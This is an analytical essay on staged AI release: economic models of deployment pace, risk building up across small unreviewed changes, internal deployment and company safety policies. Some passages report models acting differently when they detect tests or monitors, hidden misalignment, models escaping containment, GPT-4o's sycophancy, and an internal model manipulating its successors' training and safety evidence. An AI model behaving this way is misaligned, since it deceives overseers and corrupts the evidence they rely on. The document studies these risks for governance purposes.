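Running more sessions doesn't help much in detecting harms that develop slowly. One of OpenAI's worries about the GPT-4o update was that people might come to rely on the model emotionally. That could take months, so a million conversations in one week would reveal little about it. A trial can also become outdated even if the model stays the same, because people's habits change. OpenAI wrote that users had begun to seek deeply personal advice from ChatGPT much more than they had a year earlier.

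Some harms are hard to see because someone is hiding them. A person planning a serious crime has good reason to behave normally during an early stage with few users and close monitoring, and wait for general release. Models may also behave differently when they are being watched. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed catastrophic risks from its own systems in its *Risk Report* (2026). The report lists among its limitations that the models may recognize tests more often, and be more capable of acting covertly, than the company believes. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test or a monitor, results will be most misleading at the stages that are watched most carefully.

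Other harms cannot occur until a model is capable enough to cause them. Anthropic argues in its report that its current models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful aims that their developer neither intended nor noticed. It bases this partly on experience with its earlier models, which applies the reasoning behind iterative deployment to the most serious kind of risk. But Anthropic acknowledges that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

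The evaluation group METR examined this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

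If earlier models were unable to cause a catastrophe, their good safety record is weak evidence about the next model. When a night guard has no key to the vault, a year without a theft is little reason to think the guard is honest, and it does little to predict what the guard would do with a key. Similarly, a developer could release ten models without a catastrophe because none of them was able to cause one. The eleventh might be able to, and the developer would have learned little about whether it would.

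METR's October review was fairly lightweight. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although Jurkovic and colleagues stated that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published in November. It covered the risks of AI systems automating AI research, and METR had much more access to internal data. The group again agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The models' limited capability may therefore not be reassuring for much longer.

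### Is gradual release an experiment on the public?

Several people raised similar objections when OpenAI published its 2025 statement. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company deploys very often and makes only minor changes each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would fit this pattern, since some could differ significantly from anything it had deployed before. He also found it strange that the company seemed to want to rely less on theory when it could use every tool available.

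The long-running model supports Trager's point. It could work for much longer than earlier models, and tests based on those models did not reveal its most worrying behavior. A defender of iterative deployment could reply that OpenAI still found the behavior because it started with limited access, so a big change calls for a smaller first stage. That seems right for failures that a few people can observe and stop. It doesn't help if the first failure is catastrophic, so in those cases a developer needs theory and testing in isolation before anyone uses the model. Small changes are not always safe either. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, and afterwards concluded that no launch should count as small.

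Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, argued that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry would be allowed to do it. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, called OpenAI's statement an excuse to release systems into the real world without testing them properly in isolation.

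The reply to Marcus is that isolated testing also has limits. It didn't reveal what GPT-3's users would do, and in 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from environments that were supposed to contain them. These limits are a reason to use both methods, as OpenAI says it does, and to build better isolation, but they don't justify skipping a test the developer could have run. OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o for sycophancy before the launch, since it had already discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems.

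Chaudhry's charge fits the GPT-4o update better than the long-running model, which was in limited use inside the company that built it. OpenAI released the update to ChatGPT's users without announcing it in advance, and later acknowledged that its release notes had not given enough detail about the changes. Most of those users could not have known that they were helping to find out whether the new version was safe. OpenAI's later proposal for an opt-in trial partly answers this complaint.

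Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, compared AI models with medicines in *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill. Sam Altman had said that gradual iterative deployment was the best way to address AI's safety problems. Mizrahi replied that nobody would let a drug company release a drug it knew to be unsafe this way, and that releasing a flawed product repeatedly does nothing to fix it. Before selling a drug, companies must show that it is safe and effective through controlled trials with volunteers who understand the risks. Mizrahi wanted AI companies to meet the same burden of proof.

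Mizrahi is right that release alone fixes nothing. The benefit comes from the repairs that follow, some of which OpenAI had described in 2022. Drug testing is also staged. Researchers test a treatment on volunteers in several phases before it can go on sale, and Mizrahi notes that a fourth phase follows after sale begins, to study long-term effects and a larger population. Even under this strict system, researchers expect to learn from real use. But drug companies must prove their case before general sale, a requirement that AI developers mostly don't face.

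The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a drug stays the same after approval and has a limited set of uses, while a developer may change a model every few weeks and its customers keep finding new uses for it. An approval could be out of date within a month, so a regulator would have to decide which changes require a new one. Consent also works differently because a drug's side effects fall mainly on the person who takes it, who can agree to the risk. People who volunteer to test an AI model can't agree on behalf of the people who receive spam it writes or the companies whose systems it breaks into.

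## When do economic models favour releasing in stages?

Releasing an AI model in stages delays its benefits for the people who have to wait. Economic models mostly favor accepting this delay when a release is hard to undo and an early stage can reveal harm while most people are still unaffected. If the developer can easily withdraw the product, the case for stages is weaker, and releasing to everyone at once is sometimes best.

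The answer also depends on how people learn about AI's harms. If they discover harms only by using AI, holding it back delays the discovery along with the benefits. But society can learn while it waits if researchers can discover harms over time by running tests and thinking through possible misuse. Most of these economic models describe how fast a whole economy should adopt AI, but a company releasing a single AI model faces a similar choice.

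### When people learn from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, offers a simple model of learning from use. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare makes decisions in two periods. In the first, the planner chooses x, the share of possible users who get AI, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everyone). Full use brings a benefit b in each period. With probability m, AI is harmful and full use also does damage d in each period, where d is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the planner notices by the end of the first period with probability x, so releasing it to half the users gives an even chance of noticing. A discount factor D, slightly below 1, makes the second period count slightly less than the first.

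If b = 1, d = 4, m = 0.2 and D = 0.9, one period of full use is worth b − md = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 on average, so the planner is mildly optimistic.

Suppose first that the planner can withdraw AI after noticing harm. The second period is then worth nothing, but at least the damage stops. If the planner notices no harm, everyone gets AI in the second period. The expected value of the whole plan is

x(b − md) + D[(1 − mx)b − m(1 − x)d]

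The first term covers the first period. In the square brackets, 1 − mx is the probability that the planner notices nothing and collects the benefit, and m(1 − x) is the probability that AI is harmful and the planner has missed it. Increasing x raises the value of both periods, so x = 1 is best, with a value of 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92. Waiting one period is worth only 0.18, because the planner learns nothing by waiting.

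Full release can be best even when the planner expects it to do more harm than good at first. If m is 0.3, the first period loses 0.2 on average, but the planner finds out for certain whether AI is harmful, which makes the second period worth 0.63. The total of 0.43 is better than never releasing. Once m exceeds about 0.39, the expected first-period loss outweighs the second-period gain, and the planner should release to nobody. A partial release is never best in this version because each extra user adds the same expected loss and the same chance of noticing harm, so if releasing to some users is worthwhile, releasing to everyone is better.

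Now suppose that people who have adopted AI cannot give it up, perhaps because they have reorganized their work around it. A planner who notices harm can refuse to expand, but the first x users continue to lose d − b. This happens with probability mx, so it takes Dmx²(d − b) off the value of the plan. After rearranging, the value is

(x + D)(b − md) + Dm(d − b)x(1 − x)

The second term is the value of information. It is zero when x = 0, because the planner learns nothing, and zero again when x = 1, because there is nobody left to protect. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best first stage for an optimistic planner:

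x = 1/2 + (b − md) / (2Dm(d − b))

If this comes to more than 1, the planner should release to everyone. With the numbers above, x is about 0.69 and the plan is worth about 0.43, compared with 0.38 for full release at once and 0.18 for waiting. (The formula for x printed in the 2024 draft would give 0.94, but it does not follow from the draft's own payoffs.)

The same payoffs give the best first stage for other values of m, keeping b, d and D as they are:

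| Probability that AI is harmful | If the planner can withdraw it | If the planner cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | Everyone | Everyone |
| 15% to 29% | Everyone | Some users, falling from 100% to about 41% |
| 29% to 39% | Everyone | Nobody |
| Above 39% | Nobody | Nobody |

Staging therefore helps only when the planner cannot undo the release, and only at intermediate levels of risk. The gain is also fairly small. At m = 0.2, staging an irreversible release adds 0.05 to its value, whereas being able to withdraw AI adds a further 0.49. A developer choosing between careful stages and a dependable rollback should probably start with the rollback. This is another reason to host a model before publishing its weights.

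In the model, the case for stages also depends on monitoring. If the planner's chance of noticing harm falls from x to x/3, the best first stage of an irreversible release rises from 69% of users to everyone. The planner is then unlikely to learn anything in time to protect users who are held back, so there is no reason to hold them back, even though the AI is no safer. Stages would only add delay, and the sensible options are to release to everyone or to nobody.

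*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work for general readers, argues that slowing AI down makes no sense if only real use can reveal harms, but that this depends on whether society can undo a rollout. The abstract of the published version, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025), likewise says that learning from use generally favors faster adoption, and more so when adoption is reversible.

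"Reversible" here means only that the planner can prevent damage in the second period. The damage from the first period remains. For example, withdrawing an AI model that has helped someone make a biological weapon does not eliminate the weapon. The economic model can represent such a harm with a very large d, which makes full release unattractive unless m is tiny, but this is less helpful when nobody can estimate d or m.

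### What a small first stage can reveal

In the table, the first stage of a partial release always includes at least about 41% of users. Real staged releases often begin with a few dozen testers. The difference comes largely from Gans's assumption that releasing to 1% of users has only a 1% chance of revealing a harm. That assumption is too pessimistic for many faults. For example, a few hundred people can easily discover that a model gives out private data.

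Suppose instead that a release to 1% of users is certain to reveal any harm. With m = 0.2 and no way to withdraw AI, starting with that 1% is worth about 0.72, more than the 0.43 from Gans's best first stage. A small start can be best even when the planner can withdraw AI. With m = 0.3, starting small is worth about 0.63, compared with 0.43 for full release, because the planner gets the same information without exposing everyone to an expected loss.

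In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model the choice between releasing a product to everyone and testing it first. The chance of learning something from a test rises quickly with the first few users, then more slowly, and reaches certainty at some number of testers. They find that society should release the product to everyone immediately if the expected harm is low enough. Otherwise, it should test the product on a limited group and then decide whether to release or withdraw it.

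This seems closer to how companies test products, but it assumes that the testers can reveal the harm. The evidence on learning from real use showed that small trials are poor at finding harms that are rare, slow or deliberately hidden. Gans's assumption may even be too optimistic for those harms, because it implies that full release always reveals the problem within one period.

*The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a newspaper-style essay by Gans (2024), recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while the damage can still be limited. His two-period model gives this advice limited support, because it favors either a large first stage or none. The version of the model in which a few users reveal a lot supports the advice much better.

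Guerreiro and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Gans about irreversible releases. They find that the regulator should allow a release if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, and forbid it otherwise. In the irreversible version of their model, the second period carries no weight, so information that arrives then is worthless. Gans's planner cannot take AI away from the first users but can still use later information to protect everyone else.

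Which version fits depends on what the developer cannot undo. If hospitals come to rely on a hosted model, the developer can still refuse to offer it to schools, as in Gans's economic model. But if the weights leak from the first group of users, the developer can no longer keep the model from everyone else. Releasing in stages is therefore most valuable when each step is hard to undo but does not make the next step inevitable.

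### When knowledge comes with time

Gans calls it "lab learning" when society can discover harms without releasing anything. In his two-period model, this can reverse the ranking. In the earlier case, with m = 0.2 and an irreversible release, full release is still worth 0.38. But waiting is now worth 0.45 if the planner has a 50% chance of noticing any harm during the first period, however many people use AI. The planner should then release to nobody in the first period, because early users would add no information to what waiting provides.

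Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study this kind of learning in more detail in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each of an economy's many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If so, some sectors that have already switched will be unable to go back. The damage is proportional to the new technology's productivity, on the assumption that a more capable system does more harm when misused.

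Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but the longer society goes without one, the more confident it becomes that none is coming. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated probability that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The number of sectors that have adopted the technology doesn't affect how fast this estimate falls.

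The best plan is gradual, and adoption usually speeds up over time. Each sector switches when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology after a disaster, so the sectors with the least potential damage go first. This implies staging release by use. A developer might first offer a model for drafting advertisements, and much later for running a power station. Increasing only the number of users would not separate less dangerous uses from more dangerous ones.

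Acemoglu and Lensman's example gives very long delays. They assume that the damage in each sector ranges from one to five times its output and that half the sectors cannot switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology's productivity grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%, compared with 2% for the old technology.

In the model, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly only when its potential damage is large. The damage from a disaster grows along with productivity, and so much of the technology's benefit lies in the distant future that a short delay loses relatively little of it. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

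These figures illustrate the model and are not advice to wait 40 years. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about their inputs. They assume that learning comes only from the passage of time, and defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also say that early adoption may help society learn about misuse or safe use, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. But early adoption may also increase the risk.

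Both kinds of learning occur with AI, so a developer needs to identify which harms it is worried about before deciding how long to wait and how many people to include. If testing in isolation can settle the main worry, releasing to the public in stages exposes people to risk for little extra knowledge.

### Why a firm may choose the wrong pace

So far the decision-maker has been a planner who weighs everyone's gains and losses, but a company weighs mainly its own. If criminals use its AI model to commit fraud, most of the victims will have no connection to the company, and it may never have to pay for their losses.

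Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms in this position adopt a risky technology too early. In one version of their example, firms bear only the square root of the damage to society, so a sector that would do damage worth four times its output behaves as if the figure were two. Under the model's adoption rule, firms finish switching after roughly 30 years instead of about 40 in the slower-growth case, and after roughly 40 years instead of almost 60 in the faster-growth case.

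Sectors can also adopt a technology in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Taxing every sector at the same rate could slow adoption but could not correct the order. A regulator could correct it by letting low-risk sectors adopt freely and barring high-risk ones from using the technology until a set date.

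Even a company that tests its product first may make the test too large. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the developer bears less of the harm than society does and is more optimistic about the risks, so it gives too little weight to the harm a test could cause. Suppose the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of testers, which is one plausible setting of their formula. A developer whose estimated ratio of benefit to cost is twice society's will then test on four times as many people as would be best for society. A limited first stage therefore does not show that the company has chosen a suitable size.

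Making companies pay for the damage they cause would solve the problem if companies and regulators agreed about the risks. But an optimistic company expects to pay little and will still go too fast. A regulator could instead charge in advance for the damage it expects, but to set the right rate it would need to know what the company privately believes, which the company would have a reason to misreport. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favor approval in two stages. The regulator limits the number of people in the first test, then uses the results to approve or refuse a wider release. This resembles a staged release with a gate, except that the regulator controls the gate instead of the developer.

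When a company collects the revenue and strangers bear most of the harm, its usual error will be to expand too soon. But a developer may also have reasons to hold back. It may lose customers after a scandal, or gain less from AI than society does. The second possibility could make it too slow, though the models mostly leave this out.

### A limit on the rate of scaling

Another problem for a regulator who sets the pace is that the company usually knows more about the technology. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) ask what rule works best when the regulator does not know what the company will learn, or how quickly. In their model, the company learns only by developing the technology further.

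Koh and Sanguanmoo propose charging the company a fixed fee at the start, letting it develop freely up to a hard quota, and stopping it there. The company pays nothing more below the quota, so it stops voluntarily when it gets bad news. The quota guards against what they call "weak optimism", where the company is hopeful enough to continue but a regulator with exactly the same information would stop.

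An ordinary tax that rises with the level of development may not prevent this. If the harm would come as one sudden event, such as a market crash, each step without a crash makes the company a little more confident, perhaps just enough to pay the tax and take another step. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the worst-case result for society can be arbitrarily bad. A fixed quota is crude because it also stops a technology that proves safe. They find that a regulator who is also learning should adjust the quota as its beliefs change.

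*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that chooses how far to scale its technology in each period, where scaling may mean developing the technology or deploying it more widely. The company can learn by scaling up, by waiting, or from a combination of the two. For instance, a side effect may become visible only after many people have used a product for several years.

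They recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator uses only what it knows to work out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in control, and sets that path as the limit. The company may go more slowly without penalty but may not go faster, and the regulator revises the limit as evidence arrives. For an AI release, the limit might allow 100,000 users this month and up to a million next month, with the second figure depending on what the regulator learns in the first month.

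Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives society the best worst-case guarantee across every way the company might learn and every set of preferences the model allows. In the worst case, the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. The regulator then cannot do better than the path it would have chosen itself, and the speed limit does at least that well.

When a limit is set on how fast the company may release, anything the company knows that the regulator doesn't can only help. The company is more willing to gamble than society is, so when it chooses to go slower than the limit, society would want it to slow down too. If good news makes the company want to go faster, the limit holds it back until the regulator has seen enough evidence. This protection sometimes delays a safe product.

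Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only rule with the guarantee that the regulator will not later have a reason to replace. This matters because a company may ignore a limit it expects the regulator to abandon. They add that a speed limit can allow time to reduce the danger itself, for example through safety research or new laws, and that their results still hold when they include this effect.

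The theorem assumes a single company that cannot reverse its scaling. It also assumes that the technology is either good or bad, and that more of it is always better if it is good and always worse if it is bad. Finally, it assumes that the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing than society to take risks, because it bears less of the harm or collects more of the gain.

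Some of these assumptions fit AI badly. A developer that hosts its model can reverse many steps, so a strict limit may give up benefits for little extra safety. A regulator might know things the company doesn't, such as secret intelligence about how criminals use AI. Limiting one developer may also just send its users to a competitor. The guarantee concerns the worst case, so another rule could do better on average.

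Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limit should be, who should set it or how anyone would enforce it. They wrote in June 2026 that AI might still be some distance from needing any such policy, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach the following month. One incident is not enough to determine how fast companies should scale, but a regulator should revise a limit in response to this kind of evidence.

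Setting a limit also requires a way to measure scale. In the model, scale is a single number that the company cannot raise without the regulator knowing. A real release can grow in several ways, and a limit on the number of users alone would not cover new features or greater autonomy.

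## How can a series of small releases build up risk that nobody reviews?

A series of small releases can build up unreviewed risk when a company sends only large changes to its reviewing body, or compares each change only with the one before it. This can happen even when every risk estimate is honest. The main rules in force in late 2026 catch some of this risk, but they are better at catching a much more capable model than a long run of modest changes, and they rarely require a new review just because more people use a model.

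### Ten steps of 0.9%

Imagine a company whose reviewing body examines any change that adds at least 1% to the chance of serious harm in the coming year. The product team makes ten changes, each with its own 0.9% chance of causing such harm, so the reviewing body sees none of them. Once all ten are in place, the chance that none of them causes serious harm in a year is 0.991 multiplied by itself ten times. The total risk is therefore

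1 − (1 − 0.009)¹⁰ ≈ 0.086

or about 8.6%. The reviewing body would have examined a single change with less than an eighth of that risk.

This calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If all ten changes are dangerous for the same reason, such as a single filter flaw that criminals might find, the total could be as low as 0.9%. If no two of the harms could happen in the same year, the total would be 9%, only slightly higher than if the risks were independent.

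Changes can also make each other more dangerous. Gipiškis and colleagues define a risk source as something that can give rise to risk "alone or in combination". For example, a model that can read a customer's email but can't send anything is unlikely to leak secrets, and a model that can post on websites but has no access to private information is also fairly safe. If a model can do both, a malicious email might trick it into publishing the customer's files. Ten features form 45 pairs, and if each pair adds an independent 0.1% chance of serious harm, the total rises from 8.6% to about 12.7%. A team that reviews each feature separately will never estimate the risk from the pairs.

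The calculation also assumes that the risks last. If each new version replaces the previous one and removes its risk, the company never runs more than about a 0.9% risk in any year. Replacement often roughly works this way for a hosted chatbot when the company retires old versions. It does so less for features, which tend to accumulate, and not at all for published weights. A fair count should also subtract changes that reduce risk, such as a better filter.

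Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. With a threshold of 0.1%, a company could make 90 changes of 0.099% each and reach a total of about 8.5%. At two updates a week, that would take less than a year.

A better rule counts the risk added since the last review. If the limit on this running total is 1%, the second change triggers a review, because the first two together add about 1.8%. The reviewing body must then judge the total risk from all changes so far, not just the latest 1.8%. Otherwise it could approve a modest increase at each of five reviews and end up with a total risk of 8.6%.

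Nobody can measure such risks precisely enough to tell 0.9% from 1.1%, so a change that should be reviewed can more easily be judged to fall below the threshold. A team that believes its change is minor, and knows that a review would take a month, has little reason to look for the extra 0.2 percentage points.

### When the baseline moves

Comparing each model only with the previous one hides cumulative growth, even if the company measures every step correctly. Say a company reviews any model that scores more than 25% higher than the last one on tests of hacking ability. Ten releases that each improve the score by 20% will produce a model that scores about six times as high as the original without triggering a review.

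The choice of comparison can matter a great deal, as Anthropic showed in November 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for AI progress to reach, or seem likely to reach, twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. The earlier rate is the fastest Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the work. Because this baseline is fixed, a series of modest improvements adds up toward the threshold.

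Anthropic judged in a November 9 report that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet this threshold, though it called the judgment uncertain. The next day the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. A reviewing body that saw only the November 9 report would have had no reason to act.

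### When an approval stretches

An approval rests on assumptions about who will use a model and what they can do with it. A reviewing body might clear a model for 200 security researchers whose identities the company has checked. The company then extends access to the researchers' employers, then to other businesses that pass the same check, and finally to anyone who passes it. Each group resembles the one before, but by the end nobody is choosing users for their expertise or closely watching a small number of accounts. Those safeguards may have been the main reasons the body approved the release.

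A release to a familiar group can also grow large. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. That is a large deployment, though the exception may have looked minor because contractors are easier to identify than the public. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself and downgraded a verdict it had reached in February.

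New features can also extend an approval to capabilities that nobody reviewed. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that what an advanced model can do depends partly on how people instruct it, which tools it can use and which other systems it works with. They also found that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Without such a list, it is hard to tell whether a new tool enables a misuse that the original reviewers never considered.

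Calling a release a "preview" or "beta" can keep it out of review. These labels legitimately warn customers that a product may fail or disappear, but they don't show how many people use it. Google kept the "beta" label on Gmail from 2004 to 2009, by which time tens of millions of people relied on it. A review policy based on the number of users, or on what the model can do without supervision, would apply whatever the company called the product.

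### Use inside the company

Developers often deploy models internally before any release gate. By August 2026, Anthropic had built two successors to its model Claude Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Staff used Model 2, the more capable one, heavily for writing software and automating engineering work.

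Anthropic argues in its August Risk Report that some of the ways its models might misbehave are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through outside use. An outside customer can usually give a model access only to the customer's own files. Inside the company, a model may work on the code, data and tests that will shape the next model. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that such a model could have the opportunity to manipulate its successors' training and the evidence used to assess their safety. If it did, a later gate would rely on evidence the model had influenced.

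Internal access also tends to expand without an announcement or a launch date. A company might let 50 researchers try a model, then give it to all its engineers, then let it work overnight, and finally let it change important code without a person checking. A different manager may decide each step, and the model's weights can stay on the same servers throughout.

Anthropic's internal use received some review. The August report covered Model 2 and described a review process before internal deployment, but this was the company's own process. For METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the company's report, though they expected different terms in future after Anthropic announced that it would give independent evaluators more access.

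In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports placing evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. These evaluators could notice a gradual expansion that no formal review would catch, but they would still need someone with the power to stop it.

The company also plans to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step. The wait does delay one important internal use, but two weeks is short for finding subtle problems, and someone must decide which models advance the frontier. If the company compares each model only with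 its predecessor, a series of small advances could avoid the wait.

On the same day, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Such a pause protects the public from a new model's flaws, but does not by itself stop employees from using the model. Anthropic also made an earlier and larger sacrifice. According to Lotz, it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights and improve its work on alignment, which means getting models to behave as intended. Delaying training postpones both the internal and external risks of a new model.

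### Why nobody has to intend it

Software engineers learn to make small, frequent changes because these are easier to test and undo. This is usually good advice, but a team that follows it will produce a stream of updates that each look too minor for a safety review.

Responsibility can be divided along with the changes. If five teams each make two of the ten changes in the earlier example, each team is responsible for a risk of about 1.8%, but nobody is responsible for the combined 8.6%. Every manager can describe their own work accurately, and the reviewing body may reasonably assume that someone would have told it about anything serious.

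Testing rules can loosen for sensible reasons. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests every three months, and the company once finished them three days late. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy updates page that the extra time allowed better tests. The company later extended the interval to six months so that teams would not have to rush. This was reasonable, since a careful test twice a year may reveal more than a hurried one every quarter, but it also doubled the time in which improvements could accumulate between tests.

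A company should therefore check whether anyone has estimated the combined risk of everything now in use, because it will miss many cases if it looks only for bad faith.

### The case for marginal risk

The best argument for considering only marginal risk is that withholding a release may protect nobody. If criminals can download another model that gives them the same help, a company that withholds its own mainly inconveniences honest customers. OpenAI was in roughly this position by November 2019, when it released the full GPT-2 after two students published a replica.

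Anthropic has applied a version of this argument to its whole safety policy. The policy's first version defined the protections needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company promised to pause development and deployment, regardless of what competitors did, if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

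In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

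*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI changed its framework in 2025 to let the company adjust its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. The article linked this change to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly.

Critics doubt that such flexible policies restrain anyone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). For instance, an employee who joined because the company had promised to pause cannot easily undo that decision.

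Marginal risk also fits badly with ordinary safety engineering, in which an organization decides early how much risk is acceptable and then reduces the risk to that level. Ziosi and colleagues warn that new safety practices for advanced AI are often out of line with established risk management, or may undermine it. A limit on acceptable risk that rises whenever a competitor takes a bigger risk is hard to reconcile with one set in advance.

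The argument that a release adds little to existing risk becomes circular when several companies use it. Suppose two companies each allow themselves to release a model 0.9 percentage points riskier than the other's latest. After ten releases in total, the riskiest model on the market is 9 points riskier than at the start, yet the company behind each release could truthfully report that it added less than one point. If either company had refused early on, the other would have had less existing risk to cite in justifying its next release.

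Even if a capability is "available elsewhere", it may be harder to get there, as when one model takes technical skill to install and another that gives the same answers is built into a popular app. The company making the comparison has a financial interest in finding that its competitor's product is just as dangerous, so it should at least have to show that likely misusers could get the same help with about the same effort.

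The argument is weakest when a company compares a new release with its own earlier ones, because it controls its own hosted model, unlike a competitor's published weights. If releasing last month's model was a mistake, that model's availability is a poor reason to approve a slightly riskier one.

Anthropic's policy guards against some of these problems. It defines marginal risk analysis as a comparison with the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. If the company relies partly on this analysis when overall risk is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors' abilities and protections, the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the industry's total.

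The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, normally have the final say on a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. This is a sensible safeguard, but its effect depends on who decides whether marginal risk played a "major" part.

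A company can use marginal risk to decide whether a refusal would prevent harm, but it also needs to know the cumulative risk and have someone decide whether that risk is acceptable. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that, under the EU's AI Act, the moral side of that judgment should involve finding out what society as a whole would accept, and should not be left to a company's safety engineers or managers alone.

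### Which rules notice accumulation?

Five sets of rules address when a changed model needs a new assessment. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is binding. The other three are Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's own frameworks. None of the five measures every change from one fixed starting point, but some come closer than others.

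| Rules | What a change is compared with | Wider audience or new tools | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The company's last case that the risks were acceptable | Yes, if the change is material | Partly |
| SB 53 | The existing model | Only if the model is "substantially modified" | Yes, through risk assessments and summaries |
| Anthropic | Total risk in regular reports; models already analyzed in between | In regular reports, with no separate trigger | Yes, if the model is significantly riskier than earlier ones |
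| OpenAI | Existing reports on capabilities and safeguards | Yes, if the change is significant | Yes, for some major advances |
| Google DeepMind | Earlier versions of the model | Mainly through changes in capability | For some advanced research abilities |

Anthropic's early rule required comprehensive tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. Tripling both gives a ninefold rise. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended from three months to six the period over which it added up improvements made after the main training.

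That rule was useful because it let small steps add up. Three successive increases of 50% bring compute to about 3.4 times its starting level, and a fourth brings it to about 5.1 times. The fourth increase triggers new tests if compute is measured from the last model that had comprehensive tests, but none of the increases does if each is measured from the previous release. The time limit was meant to catch gains from better training or tools that might not show up as a large rise in compute.

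The rule did not count users directly, and Anthropic found the fixed schedule too rigid. Since February 2026 it has instead published a Risk Report every three to six months. The version of the policy that took effect in July requires each report to cover all publicly deployed models and estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. This comes closer to measuring cumulative risk than testing each new model does. In its February report, Anthropic contrasted this wider view with the system cards it publishes at each release, which focus on what a particular model can do.

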